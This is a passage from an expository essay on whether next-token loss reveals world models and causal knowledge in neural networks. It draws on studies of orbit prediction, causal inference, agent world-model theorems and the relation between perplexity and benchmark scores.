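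Continuous coordinates remove the bins but make the model unstable. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors soon send the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by training the model to predict the correct next position from past positions with random noise added. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred tokens.

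Even with these changes, a transformer that could see 100 past positions did not represent the force precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions available to the model. Two are enough in Newtonian mechanics, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. All of the simulated planets orbited the same star, with Gm₂ = 1, and the researchers measured the force per unit of planet mass. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, so the problem of the missing mass doesn't arise. Linear probes gave these results:

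| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

The probes for the ellipse covered its long and short axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. Between the two extremes, force gradually became less readable and the ellipse more readable as the context grew.

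Anyone who chose between these models by prediction error would reject the one that encodes the force most precisely. The longer context helps when the inputs are noisy. If each coordinate has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the straight-line part of the formula has an error of about 0.22, whereas gravity changes the next position by only 0.04 at a distance of 1 with the study's time step of 0.2. A model with 100 positions can average out much of the noise by fitting a curve to all of them.

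### Whether the ellipse is a lesser structure

Liu and colleagues call the long-context model a curve-fitter and the short-context model a physicist, arguing that scientific understanding requires learning the mechanism that generates the data. But for these orbits, the ellipse is an exact description. If the star's mass is fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse. Its velocity can in turn be calculated from the ellipse, its place on it and its direction of travel. Both descriptions therefore contain all the information relevant to the planet's future, and they describe the same causal states.

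*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) supports treating the ellipse as real knowledge. In this philosophical account, understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, but the model doesn't have to share the mathematical form of the underlying dynamics. Freeborn also describes a more demanding scientific ideal, in which a few principles explain many phenomena. Kepler's ellipses are just as true of a lone planet around a star as Newton's laws, but Newton's laws come closer to this ideal because they also cover cannonballs.

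The two models can be separated by a question that the training data never asked. Suppose something knocks the planet off course. It immediately starts moving along a new ellipse. After two observations, a model with a context of two sees only the new motion and can carry on as before. A model with a context of 100 still sees a mixture of both ellipses for almost a hundred steps, and no single ellipse fits them. The pull of a second large planet would also favour the force description, since the path would no longer be an exact ellipse and the new pull could simply be added to the old one. (A trained network would still need some way to learn about the second planet.)

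If the star's mass changed, the short-context model would go on using the mass it was trained with, because two positions contain no information about the mass. A longer path does contain that information, but a model trained on only one star might not have learned to use it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model of forces would generalize further beyond its training data, but their experiments don't test this. Which model has the better structure therefore depends on which changes the user needs it to handle.

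### Checking accuracy against simpler simulators

A model can get a high R² on a slow-moving system without learning anything about its dynamics, so even an R² of 0.9999 may not show that it has learned them. *Persistence Floors* (Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman, 2026) recommends comparing every learned simulator with a predictor that copies the last observation. One of the paper's own navigation models explained 97.94% of the variance in its target, while copying explained 99.62%. The paper measures improvement over copying with lift, which places a model's score between two reference points, as Garg does for probes. Lift is 0 for a model that only matches copying, 1 for a perfect model, and negative for a model that does worse than copying. When the score is R², lift equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to copying's, which gives the navigation model a lift of about −4.4.

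Surazhsky and colleagues found that 11 of 14 recent papers reporting the quality of a world model's predictions gave no simple baseline. Adding one can change how a comparison looks. In one published table for a simulated pushing task, four of the five methods scored worse on a standard measure of visual similarity than using a copy of the previous video frame as the prediction for the next.

The orbit transformer passes this check easily. Vafa and colleagues published the squared errors needed to calculate its lift:

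| Steps ahead | Error of copying | Error of the transformer | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.90 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 4.04 × 10⁻² | 3.74 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.999 |

Copying each planet's current position would have scored an R² of about 0.998 one step ahead, measured against always predicting the orbit's average position. The transformer's error is about 6,000 times smaller than copying's, so its score isn't explained by planets moving little between steps. A stricter baseline would continue each planet's motion in a straight line. Over one week this is nearly perfect for the outer planets, so only longer forecasts can show whether a model has learned how their orbits curve. High lift over copying can also be misleading if the target includes something that changes quickly but is trivial to predict, such as a step counter, because copying gets it wrong every time.

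Baselines show whether a model is better than nothing, but not how wrong its dynamics are. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, address this by scoring simulators with known errors alongside the model. Their system is a pendulum driven by a motor, with an equation of motion that has three terms, for gravity, damping and control. They multiplied the terms' coefficients by random factors whose size depends on a number ε. At ε = 0.5, the gravity term could be wrong by a factor of up to 2.7 and the other two by up to 1.65. The table compares these simulators with the standard version of a trained world model called TD-MPC2, ten steps ahead:

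| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact simulator | 1 |
| Simulator with ε = 0.05 | 0.945 |
| Simulator with ε = 0.1 | 0.896 |
| Simulator with ε = 0.2 | 0.810 |
| Simulator with ε = 0.5 | 0.589 |
| Trained model | 0.577 |
| Memorizer, which looks up the most similar stored observation | 0.277 |
| No motion | 0 |

The trained model is clearly more accurate than the memorizer, but only about as accurate as a simulator with badly wrong coefficients. At 25 steps its score was −0.013, no better than predicting no motion. Francisco and colleagues warn that a score similar to the simulator's does not mean the model has recovered a corresponding share of the equation. Their measure compares the shapes of two paths and allows for differences in timing, so different kinds of error can produce the same score.

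The same method would suit orbits, because a small error in the law of gravity has a visible effect. If the force weakened with the 2.1 power of distance instead of the square, a nearly circular orbit would no longer close, and its closest point to the star would shift by about 19.5 degrees every orbit. With a power of 2.01, the shift would be about 1.8 degrees. An evaluator could simulate several such laws and report which one is as inaccurate as the trained model. A network that fits perfect ellipses would also score very well, so this test would measure how accurately the model predicts motion, but not whether it computes a force.

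## Testing for cause and effect

An intervention is a change that comes from outside the system, such as knocking a planet off course. A model can predict everything its source produces and still be wrong about what an intervention would do. In the simplest cases, the model's loss carries no information about the intervention's effect.

### Two causal models with the same perplexity

Suppose a source outputs pairs of bits, X and then Y. Either X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it correctly with probability 0.9, or Y is the fair coin flip and X copies it correctly with probability 0.9. In both cases, 00 and 11 each have probability 0.45, and 01 and 10 each have probability 0.05, so the lowest possible loss is 1 bit for X and 0.469 bits for Y, a perplexity of 1.66 per symbol.

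Now someone sets X to 1 by hand. If X causes Y, then Y will be 1 with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, then Y will still be 1 with probability 0.5. A hidden cause would also produce the same pairs. In the last row of the table, X always copies a hidden fair coin, and Y copies that coin with probability 0.9.

| Causal model | Chance that Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
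|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden coin causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The general rule is to write the joint distribution as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, then delete the factor for the variable that someone sets. If X causes Y, the product is P(x)P(y | x), and setting X leaves P(y | x). If Y causes X, the product is P(y)P(x | y), and setting X leaves P(y).

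A language model also multiplies P(x) by P(y | x) here, but only because X comes first in the text. If Y came first, the model would learn P(y) and P(x | y) instead. The order of prediction is therefore not evidence of causal direction.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Observation, written P(y | x), covers questions such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), covers what would happen if someone set X to x, such as whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Answering a question requires information from its own level or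 a higher one.

The first two levels can give opposite answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug. Of the people who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps the quarter of the population with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and doctors mostly give it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people have. A model trained on these patients' records would correctly predict that a treated patient will probably survive, but a health official who treated everyone because of that prediction would cause many deaths.

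Even perfect experiments can fail to determine what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different. Suppose X causes Y in the coin example through one of two mechanisms. In the first, copying fails at random 10% of the time and gives the opposite bit. In the second, Y copies X in 80% of pairs, is 1 regardless of X in 10%, and is 0 regardless of X in the remaining 10%. No experiment that sets X can distinguish the two, since Y matches X with probability 0.9 in both. But they differ on what would have happened in a pair where both bits were 1 if X had been 0. Under the first mechanism, Y would certainly have been 0, because the copying worked on that occasion. Under the second, Y would still have been 1 with probability 1/9.

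Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every causal model, there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects of intervention. They also prove that for almost every model, there is another that agrees with it on all experiments but differs on some counterfactual.

They stress that this does not make causal inference impossible, because assumptions can fill the gap. In the drug example, someone who knows that doctors decide by the symptom alone can calculate the effect from the records:

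P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

where z says whether the patient has the symptom. About 24% of people have it, and all of them survive if treated. Of the other 76%, only 1.6% survive if treated. The weighted average is the correct 25%. Without knowing how the doctors decide, nobody could tell from the survival rates that this was the right calculation.

### Graphs with equal likelihood

With three or more variables, observation can determine the direction of some arrows. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out which graphs observation cannot tell apart. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states their result that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the graph without its arrowheads) and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable, X → Z ← Y, where no arrow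 joins X and Y.

There are four ways to add arrowheads to a skeleton that links X to Z and Z to Y. Three of them, X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y, make X and Y independent given Z. These three can produce exactly the same distributions, so their best achievable likelihoods are always equal.

In the v-structure X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent until Z is known. For example, if X and Y are separate coin flips and Z is a bell that rings when they match, the flips are independent, but once you know whether the bell rang, you can work out one flip from the other. A predictor built on any of the other three graphs would have a higher loss on this source than one built on the v-structure. This reasoning assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the observed ones.

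### Experiments recorded in text

Pearl concludes that a system which only optimizes some property of observed data stays at the level of observation, whatever its objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data need not be observational. For example, a scientific paper reports the results of interventions, so a model can get interventional data just by reading it.

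In the coin example, suppose some lines of the text report that an experimenter set X to a random value and then observed Y. If X causes Y, a predictor that assumes Y causes X gives Y even odds on those lines, and its loss is 0.531 bits higher on each. These lines make the loss depend on causal direction, though the effect may be small. If one line in 10,000 reports an experiment, the average extra loss is about 0.00005 bits per line, which is easy to miss for the same reason as the errors in the even process.

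Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a passive learner could work out causal relations that its training data never contained. Each task had five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph. An expert set each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A transformer learned to imitate records of the expert. In all of these records D had no influence on E, even indirectly, but in the test D was the strongest influence on E. The transformer ran its own experiments, discovered the link and achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of two simple rules of thumb or two strategies based on correlations.

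They also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model, trained only to predict text, on a game in which either colour, shape or texture secretly determined the right object. The prompt included four worked examples, which covered two of these properties. The model could experiment and find the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

The reply holds only if the training data contain interventions and their results, over enough different systems for a general strategy to be worth learning, and if the model can intervene when it meets a new system. In a follow-up test, agents that could only watch the new system did worse. The systems were small graphs without loops, and the researchers chose the language model's examples by how well they worked. The study therefore shows that this kind of learning is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary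 pretraining. For a particular causal claim, an evaluator still has to ask whether the training text is likely to report a relevant experiment.

### What competence implies

Success at acting can be stronger evidence of causal knowledge than low loss. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that sees some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best possible decision rule. They prove that if an agent has no regret under a large set of interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links.

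The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose the agent in the coin example has to guess Y without seeing either bit. The tester announces that X will be set to 1 with probability p, and that otherwise Y will be set to 0. If X causes Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.9p, so an optimal agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when p passes 5/9. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.5p, and the agent has no reason to switch at any p. The tester can therefore work out the causal direction and the 0.9 from whether and where the agent switches.

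The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions, including those on variables it cannot observe. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that does not depend on the other variables. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem does not hold for a few finely balanced environments. The original proof also required that the agent's decision not affect the environment, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed this restriction.

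Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules don't change. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals. If the agent achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, its choices determine the probability P of each transition between states to within

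√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For δ = 0.1 and n = 101, a transition with a probability of 0.5 is known to within 0.075. For a probability of 0.01 the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so even a very capable agent can know little about rare events. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and infer from its first action which one is more likely to succeed. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, although the agents failed completely at some goals.

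Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next action, even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Looking one step ahead is therefore not enough here either. Success at longer goals still leaves some causal questions open. If each state consists of X and Y, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether X affects Y or Y affects X within a single time step, but it would need to know this to adapt to interventions on X or Y. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers environments that the agent sees only in part.

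Competence, as these theorems define it, differs from low loss in two ways. It has to hold for every goal or intervention in the set, so frequent successes cannot make up for a rare failure, and the set includes situations that the training source might never produce. An ordinary benchmark score has neither property, because it averages over tasks that usually come from familiar conditions. To use the theorem about interventions, an evaluator would first have to test the agent under interventions. The theorems are also about the information contained in an agent's choices, and do not establish whether the agent uses that information to plan.

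### Changing an action and checking the consequence

For a model that predicts the results of actions, the most direct test is to change an action and see whether the prediction changes correctly. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, did this with a simulated robot arm. They ran the simulator from a chosen state, reset it to exactly the same state, and ran it again with a small change to the first action. The difference between the two outcomes is the true effect, Δ. The same two runs in the learned model give the predicted effect, Δ̂. The score is

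AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖,

averaged so that larger true effects count for more. If the change really moves an object by 4 cm and the model predicts 1 cm in the same direction, AP is 0.75. A perfect model scores 0, a model that ignores the change scores 1, and a model that is worse than that scores above 1. Any constant error in the predicted position cancels out, so the score isolates the effect of the action.

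Gaggar and colleagues retrained TD-MPC2's motion predictor on three datasets of 100,000 interactions each. One contained successful demonstrations, another demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, and the third covered the workspace in a uniform grid. The table gives the results for inserting a peg into a box.

| Training data | State error, 1 step | AP, 1 step | State error, 5 steps | AP, 5 steps |
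|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.025 | 0.89 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Demonstrations with noise | 0.025 | 0.65 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Uniform grid | 0.075 | 0.98 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

After one step, the two models trained on demonstrations have the same state error, but the one trained without noise is much worse at predicting the effect of a changed action. A likely reason is that an expert's action depends on the situation, so a model can often predict what happens next from the situation alone. Random noise breaks that dependence, as a small experiment would. In a cube-pushing task, however, the model trained with noise had the worse AP after one step (1.31 against 0.76), apparently because it exaggerated small effects.

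Some of the error comes from the linear probe that translates the model's internal state into positions. Even perfect predictions of that state would have scored 0.30 after one step and 0.19 after five in the peg task. Gaggar and colleagues also leave open how closely AP relates to success at planning. The test needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. Without one, repeated trials with randomly chosen actions could estimate average effects. Another useful check is whether the model predicts no change in things the action cannot affect, since a model that has learned only correlations may fail it.

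### Whether better prediction makes better agents

Several recent methods train language-model agents to predict what they will observe after an action, in the hope that they will act better. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the content of those predictions matters. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on text-based household tasks in ALFWorld. In one version, the model earned a reward when its prediction resembled the true next observation. In another, the researchers swapped the targets, so that each prediction was compared with an observation from a different situation. In a third, a coin flip decided the reward. They then measured how often each agent completed a task on a single attempt, with and without a list of the possible actions.

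| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success with list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 8.95% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 14.52% |
| Random reward | 52.75% | 30.41% | 14.34% |

With the list, training on mismatched observations kept about 89% of the improvement in success, although the agent's predictions became worse than before training. Che and colleagues made two further comparisons, one with a different training method and one in ScienceWorld, an environment for simple science experiments. Across all three, mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points and first-attempt success by 0.51 to 2.75 points. (The paper writes these as percentages, but its results table shows that they are differences in points.)

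The small differences in success need careful interpretation. In ScienceWorld, success rose from 0.73% to only 1.65% with true observations and 1.14% with mismatched ones, so the half-point difference between them was more than half of the gain from true observations. The 2.75-point figure also excludes the ALFWorld tests without a list, where the agent trained on mismatched observations did better by 5.57 points.

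Much of the improvement seems to have come from changes in how the agents chose actions. In the tests with a list, the untrained model repeated itself in 24.7% of its steps, compared with 2% to 3% for the three trained versions in the table. The trained agents also considered more alternatives and made fewer invalid moves. Correct observations helped agents pick the right action first time when they had a list, but over 64 attempts the agent with random rewards solved slightly more of the tasks (87% against 84%).

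This doesn't contradict the theorem about agents and goals, because Che and colleagues measured what the agents wrote when asked for a prediction, whereas the theorem concerns the model implied by their choices. Mismatched training could have made the written predictions worse while leaving most of the knowledge behind the choices intact. The study also used small models, and Che and colleagues cite an experiment with Rubik's Cubes in which training on true states did lead to larger gains from later training. But an agent's improvement after learning to predict doesn't by itself show that it has a better model of its environment. Showing that would require a comparison with an agent trained the same way on the wrong observations.

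## How well loss predicts ability in real language models

Researchers in many of the experiments so far chose the task or the training so that loss would be a poor guide. Across ordinary language models, loss has predicted benchmark scores well, though some studies have found large exceptions. The studies that disagree mostly differ in how much their models vary in quality, whether the models share training data, whether the scores average over many tasks, and whether the models received further training after next-token prediction.

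### Comparing models with different tokenizers

A model whose tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces makes fewer but harder predictions. A fair comparison therefore adds up the loss over the whole text and divides by a length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, usually the number of bytes:

bits per byte = (number of tokens × loss per token in nats) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Suppose two models with different tokenizers predict the same 1,000-byte text:

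| Model | Tokens | Loss per token (nats) | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 0.866 |
| B | 200 | 2.8 | 16.4 | 0.808 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but model B predicts the text better, with a total loss of 560 nats compared with 600 for model A. Bits per character works the same way as bits per byte, and the two are nearly equal for plain English because almost every character takes one byte. Both models should also get the same amount of earlier text, since more context makes prediction easier.

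### Compression and benchmark averages

Any predictive model can serve as a lossless compressor, and its loss in bits is the length of the compressed text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how well 31 public models compressed recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. All were base models, which have had only next-token training. The researchers then compared bits per character with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation between the two averages was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line, and a model's average score typically differed from the line by 3.1 points. (This figure covers at most 19 models, because the researchers tested the 12 specialized coding and mathematics models only in their own subjects.)

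Loss predicted benchmark scores better when it was measured on text suited to the benchmark. Loss on web pages had a correlation of −0.890 with scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, while loss on textbooks reached −0.930. Loss on code predicted general knowledge much less well. Three Qwen models did better at mathematics than their loss predicted. They gave unusually high probabilities to the benchmarks' questions, which suggested that some of the questions had been in their training data, so Huang and colleagues left these models out of the fit for mathematics.

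A correlation of −0.93 is strong evidence that loss separates good models from poor ones, but the strength of the correlation depends on how much the models differ. If their bits per character had varied only a third as much, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would have been about −0.64. When two models' losses predict scores 2 points apart and each score has a scatter of 3.1 points, the model with the higher predicted score will have the lower actual score about one time in three (assuming independent, normally distributed errors). The study therefore gives little support for using loss to choose between two models whose losses are nearly equal.

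### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether models with equal loss have equal scores when the data, tokenizer and architecture stay the same. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested versions saved during training on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, even when one was small and trained for a long time and the other was large and trained briefly. Another 28 models, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994.

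Scores on four benchmarks were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. The benchmarks were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Other researchers had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, since the probability a model gives the right answer might rise steadily long before that answer becomes its top choice. Du and colleagues therefore scored the two exams by that probability, but the threshold remained.

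The figure of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and mixture of text. Later work also casts doubt on whether such a threshold marks a new ability. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the benchmarks, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. When they fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data before testing, the jumps in performance largely vanished. A model that scores at chance may therefore be unfamiliar with the task rather than unable to learn it.

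### Averages and single tasks

Developers would like to predict the scores of an expensive model before training it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed a formula for the share of benchmark answers that a model with loss L gets wrong:

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL),

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to smaller models. They trained 104 models and used some of the cheaper ones to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much compute. The table shows how far the predictions were from the true error rates, as a percentage of the true rate.

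| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The average is much easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and of similar size, averaging would cut the error to about a quarter. The best result, an error of 0.05%, was also partly luck, since the prediction would have been off by 10.64% without the largest of the models used for the fit.

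In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks because at least one small model scored well above chance on each, and they also reported that performance on individual tasks was hard to predict. The 39% figure measures how often one kind of curve fits, which is a stricter test than whether loss is informative. When scores jump at a certain loss, the curve doesn't fit, but loss may still separate models that can do the task from those that can't.

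Some failures to predict ability from loss came from the experimental setup rather than the task. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, when the models' losses covered a narrow range, but a trend appeared when the range was wider. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments and improved steadily in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

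### Shared training data

The data a model trains on strongly affects what its loss predicts. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved models to compare loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The results for models trained on one dataset fell along a curve of the form

L_task ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task,

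where E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that training on that dataset can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the dataset moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or switching from a transformer to Mamba generally moved it only slightly, and model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference.

This suggests that two models with the same training data and the same loss on general text will have similar losses on benchmark answers. Their accuracies are less certain to match, because a model can give the right answer a high probability and a wrong answer an even higher one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the Mamba model's loss followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

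When models have different training data, the choice of test text can change which of them looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When they measured loss on C4 text, models from the two groups with the same loss had the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, which raised the C4 models' loss on code without hurting their HellaSwag scores. On the reading test CoQA, switching from C4 text to code reversed which training set looked better.

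A single average loss can therefore be a poor basis for choosing a model. *Paloma* (2023) found that no single source of test text gave perplexities that correlated well with every benchmark, although it compared only six models and their benchmark rankings were unstable. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) combined losses from many parts of the web, giving more weight to those that best tracked a chosen benchmark. The combination accurately ranked even models that had not been used to choose the weights. Many of the models it misranked were trained on unusual data, such as code, several languages or text written by GPT-4.

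By October 2026, some researchers were treating the link between loss and ability as a working assumption. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call it the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it when the training data stay the same. They also found another reason small models' losses are hard to compare, which is that fewer training settings give a loss close to the best. With 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not see how loss depended on size, but with 256 the relationship was clear. If researchers compare two small models without this much tuning, one may have a lower loss only because its settings happened to be better.

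### Different architectures

Shared data and a shared tokenizer are not always enough. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained models with ten architectures on C4 with the same tokenizer, then fine-tuned them on the language-understanding collections GLUE and SuperGLUE and the reading test SQuAD. Some models with equal losses had very different scores:

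| Model | Parameters | Loss (nats) | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Base | 223 million | 1.75 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| LConv XL | 2.3 billion | 1.75 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |
| Transformer Large | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| ALBERT Small | 15 million | 2.36 | 73.7 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| ALBERT Large | 34 million | 2.20 | 62.9 | 54.1 | 27.3 |

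LConv replaces attention with convolutions, which combine nearby words. Tay and colleagues suggest that this makes it hard to relate separate parts of an input, as many SuperGLUE tasks require. Funnel shortens the sequence as it passes through the network. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. Its larger version had a lower loss but much worse scores on all three tests. But among the five standard transformers in the study, every drop in loss came with higher scores.

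Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture made little difference, but they compared a narrower set of designs (GPT, Llama and Mamba) and did not fine-tune them. Loss is therefore a safer guide to ability when models have similar architectures, especially if someone plans to fine-tune them.

### Training after next-token prediction

Even for a single model, a lower loss can lead to worse results after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The model's benchmark scores before fine-tuning kept rising up to 3 trillion training tokens. But after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on several tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. It did about as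 well as a version with half as much training.

The saved versions came from one training run, so they were also saved at different learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. Models trained for longer lost more performance, much as models at sharp minima do. Eventually the extra damage from noise outweighed the benefit of more training. Fine-tuning with a high enough fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. The researchers did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may begin later in larger models or depend on how much fine-tuning changes them.

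The best evidence that loss predicts results after fine-tuning comes from *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who compared optimizers.) They fine-tuned 61 public models with up to 14 billion parameters, training each model separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks. They also measured the models' bits per byte on Wikipedia articles, StackExchange posts and scientific papers from 2025, which were too new to have been in any model's pretraining data.

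They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ between a ranking by perplexity and a ranking by benchmark score. They left Gemma models out of these comparisons because the testing software measured their perplexity unreliably.

| Models | Perplexity measured | Benchmark measured | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
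|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Before fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | 0.48 | 74% |
| All | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | 0.74 | 87% |
| Base models only | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | 0.78 | 89% |
| Instruction-tuned models only | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | 0.51 | 76% |

When models are equally prepared, their perplexity and benchmark scores agree much better, probably because models whose earlier training happened to resemble a benchmark have less of an advantage. A base model's perplexity also predicts how well it will do after fine-tuning. Perplexity is a much weaker predictor for instruction-tuned models, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making ordinary text harder for the model to predict. A user who compares a base model with a chat model by perplexity may therefore choose the wrong one.

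These results are compatible with the damage from longer training, because a measure can rank a wide range of models well and still misorder two similar ones. Zhang and colleagues compared models as different as Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-14B, whereas the two versions of OLMo-1B differed by only a few percent. Size probably also explains some of the agreement, since the main factor behind the fine-tuned scores rose with pretraining compute.

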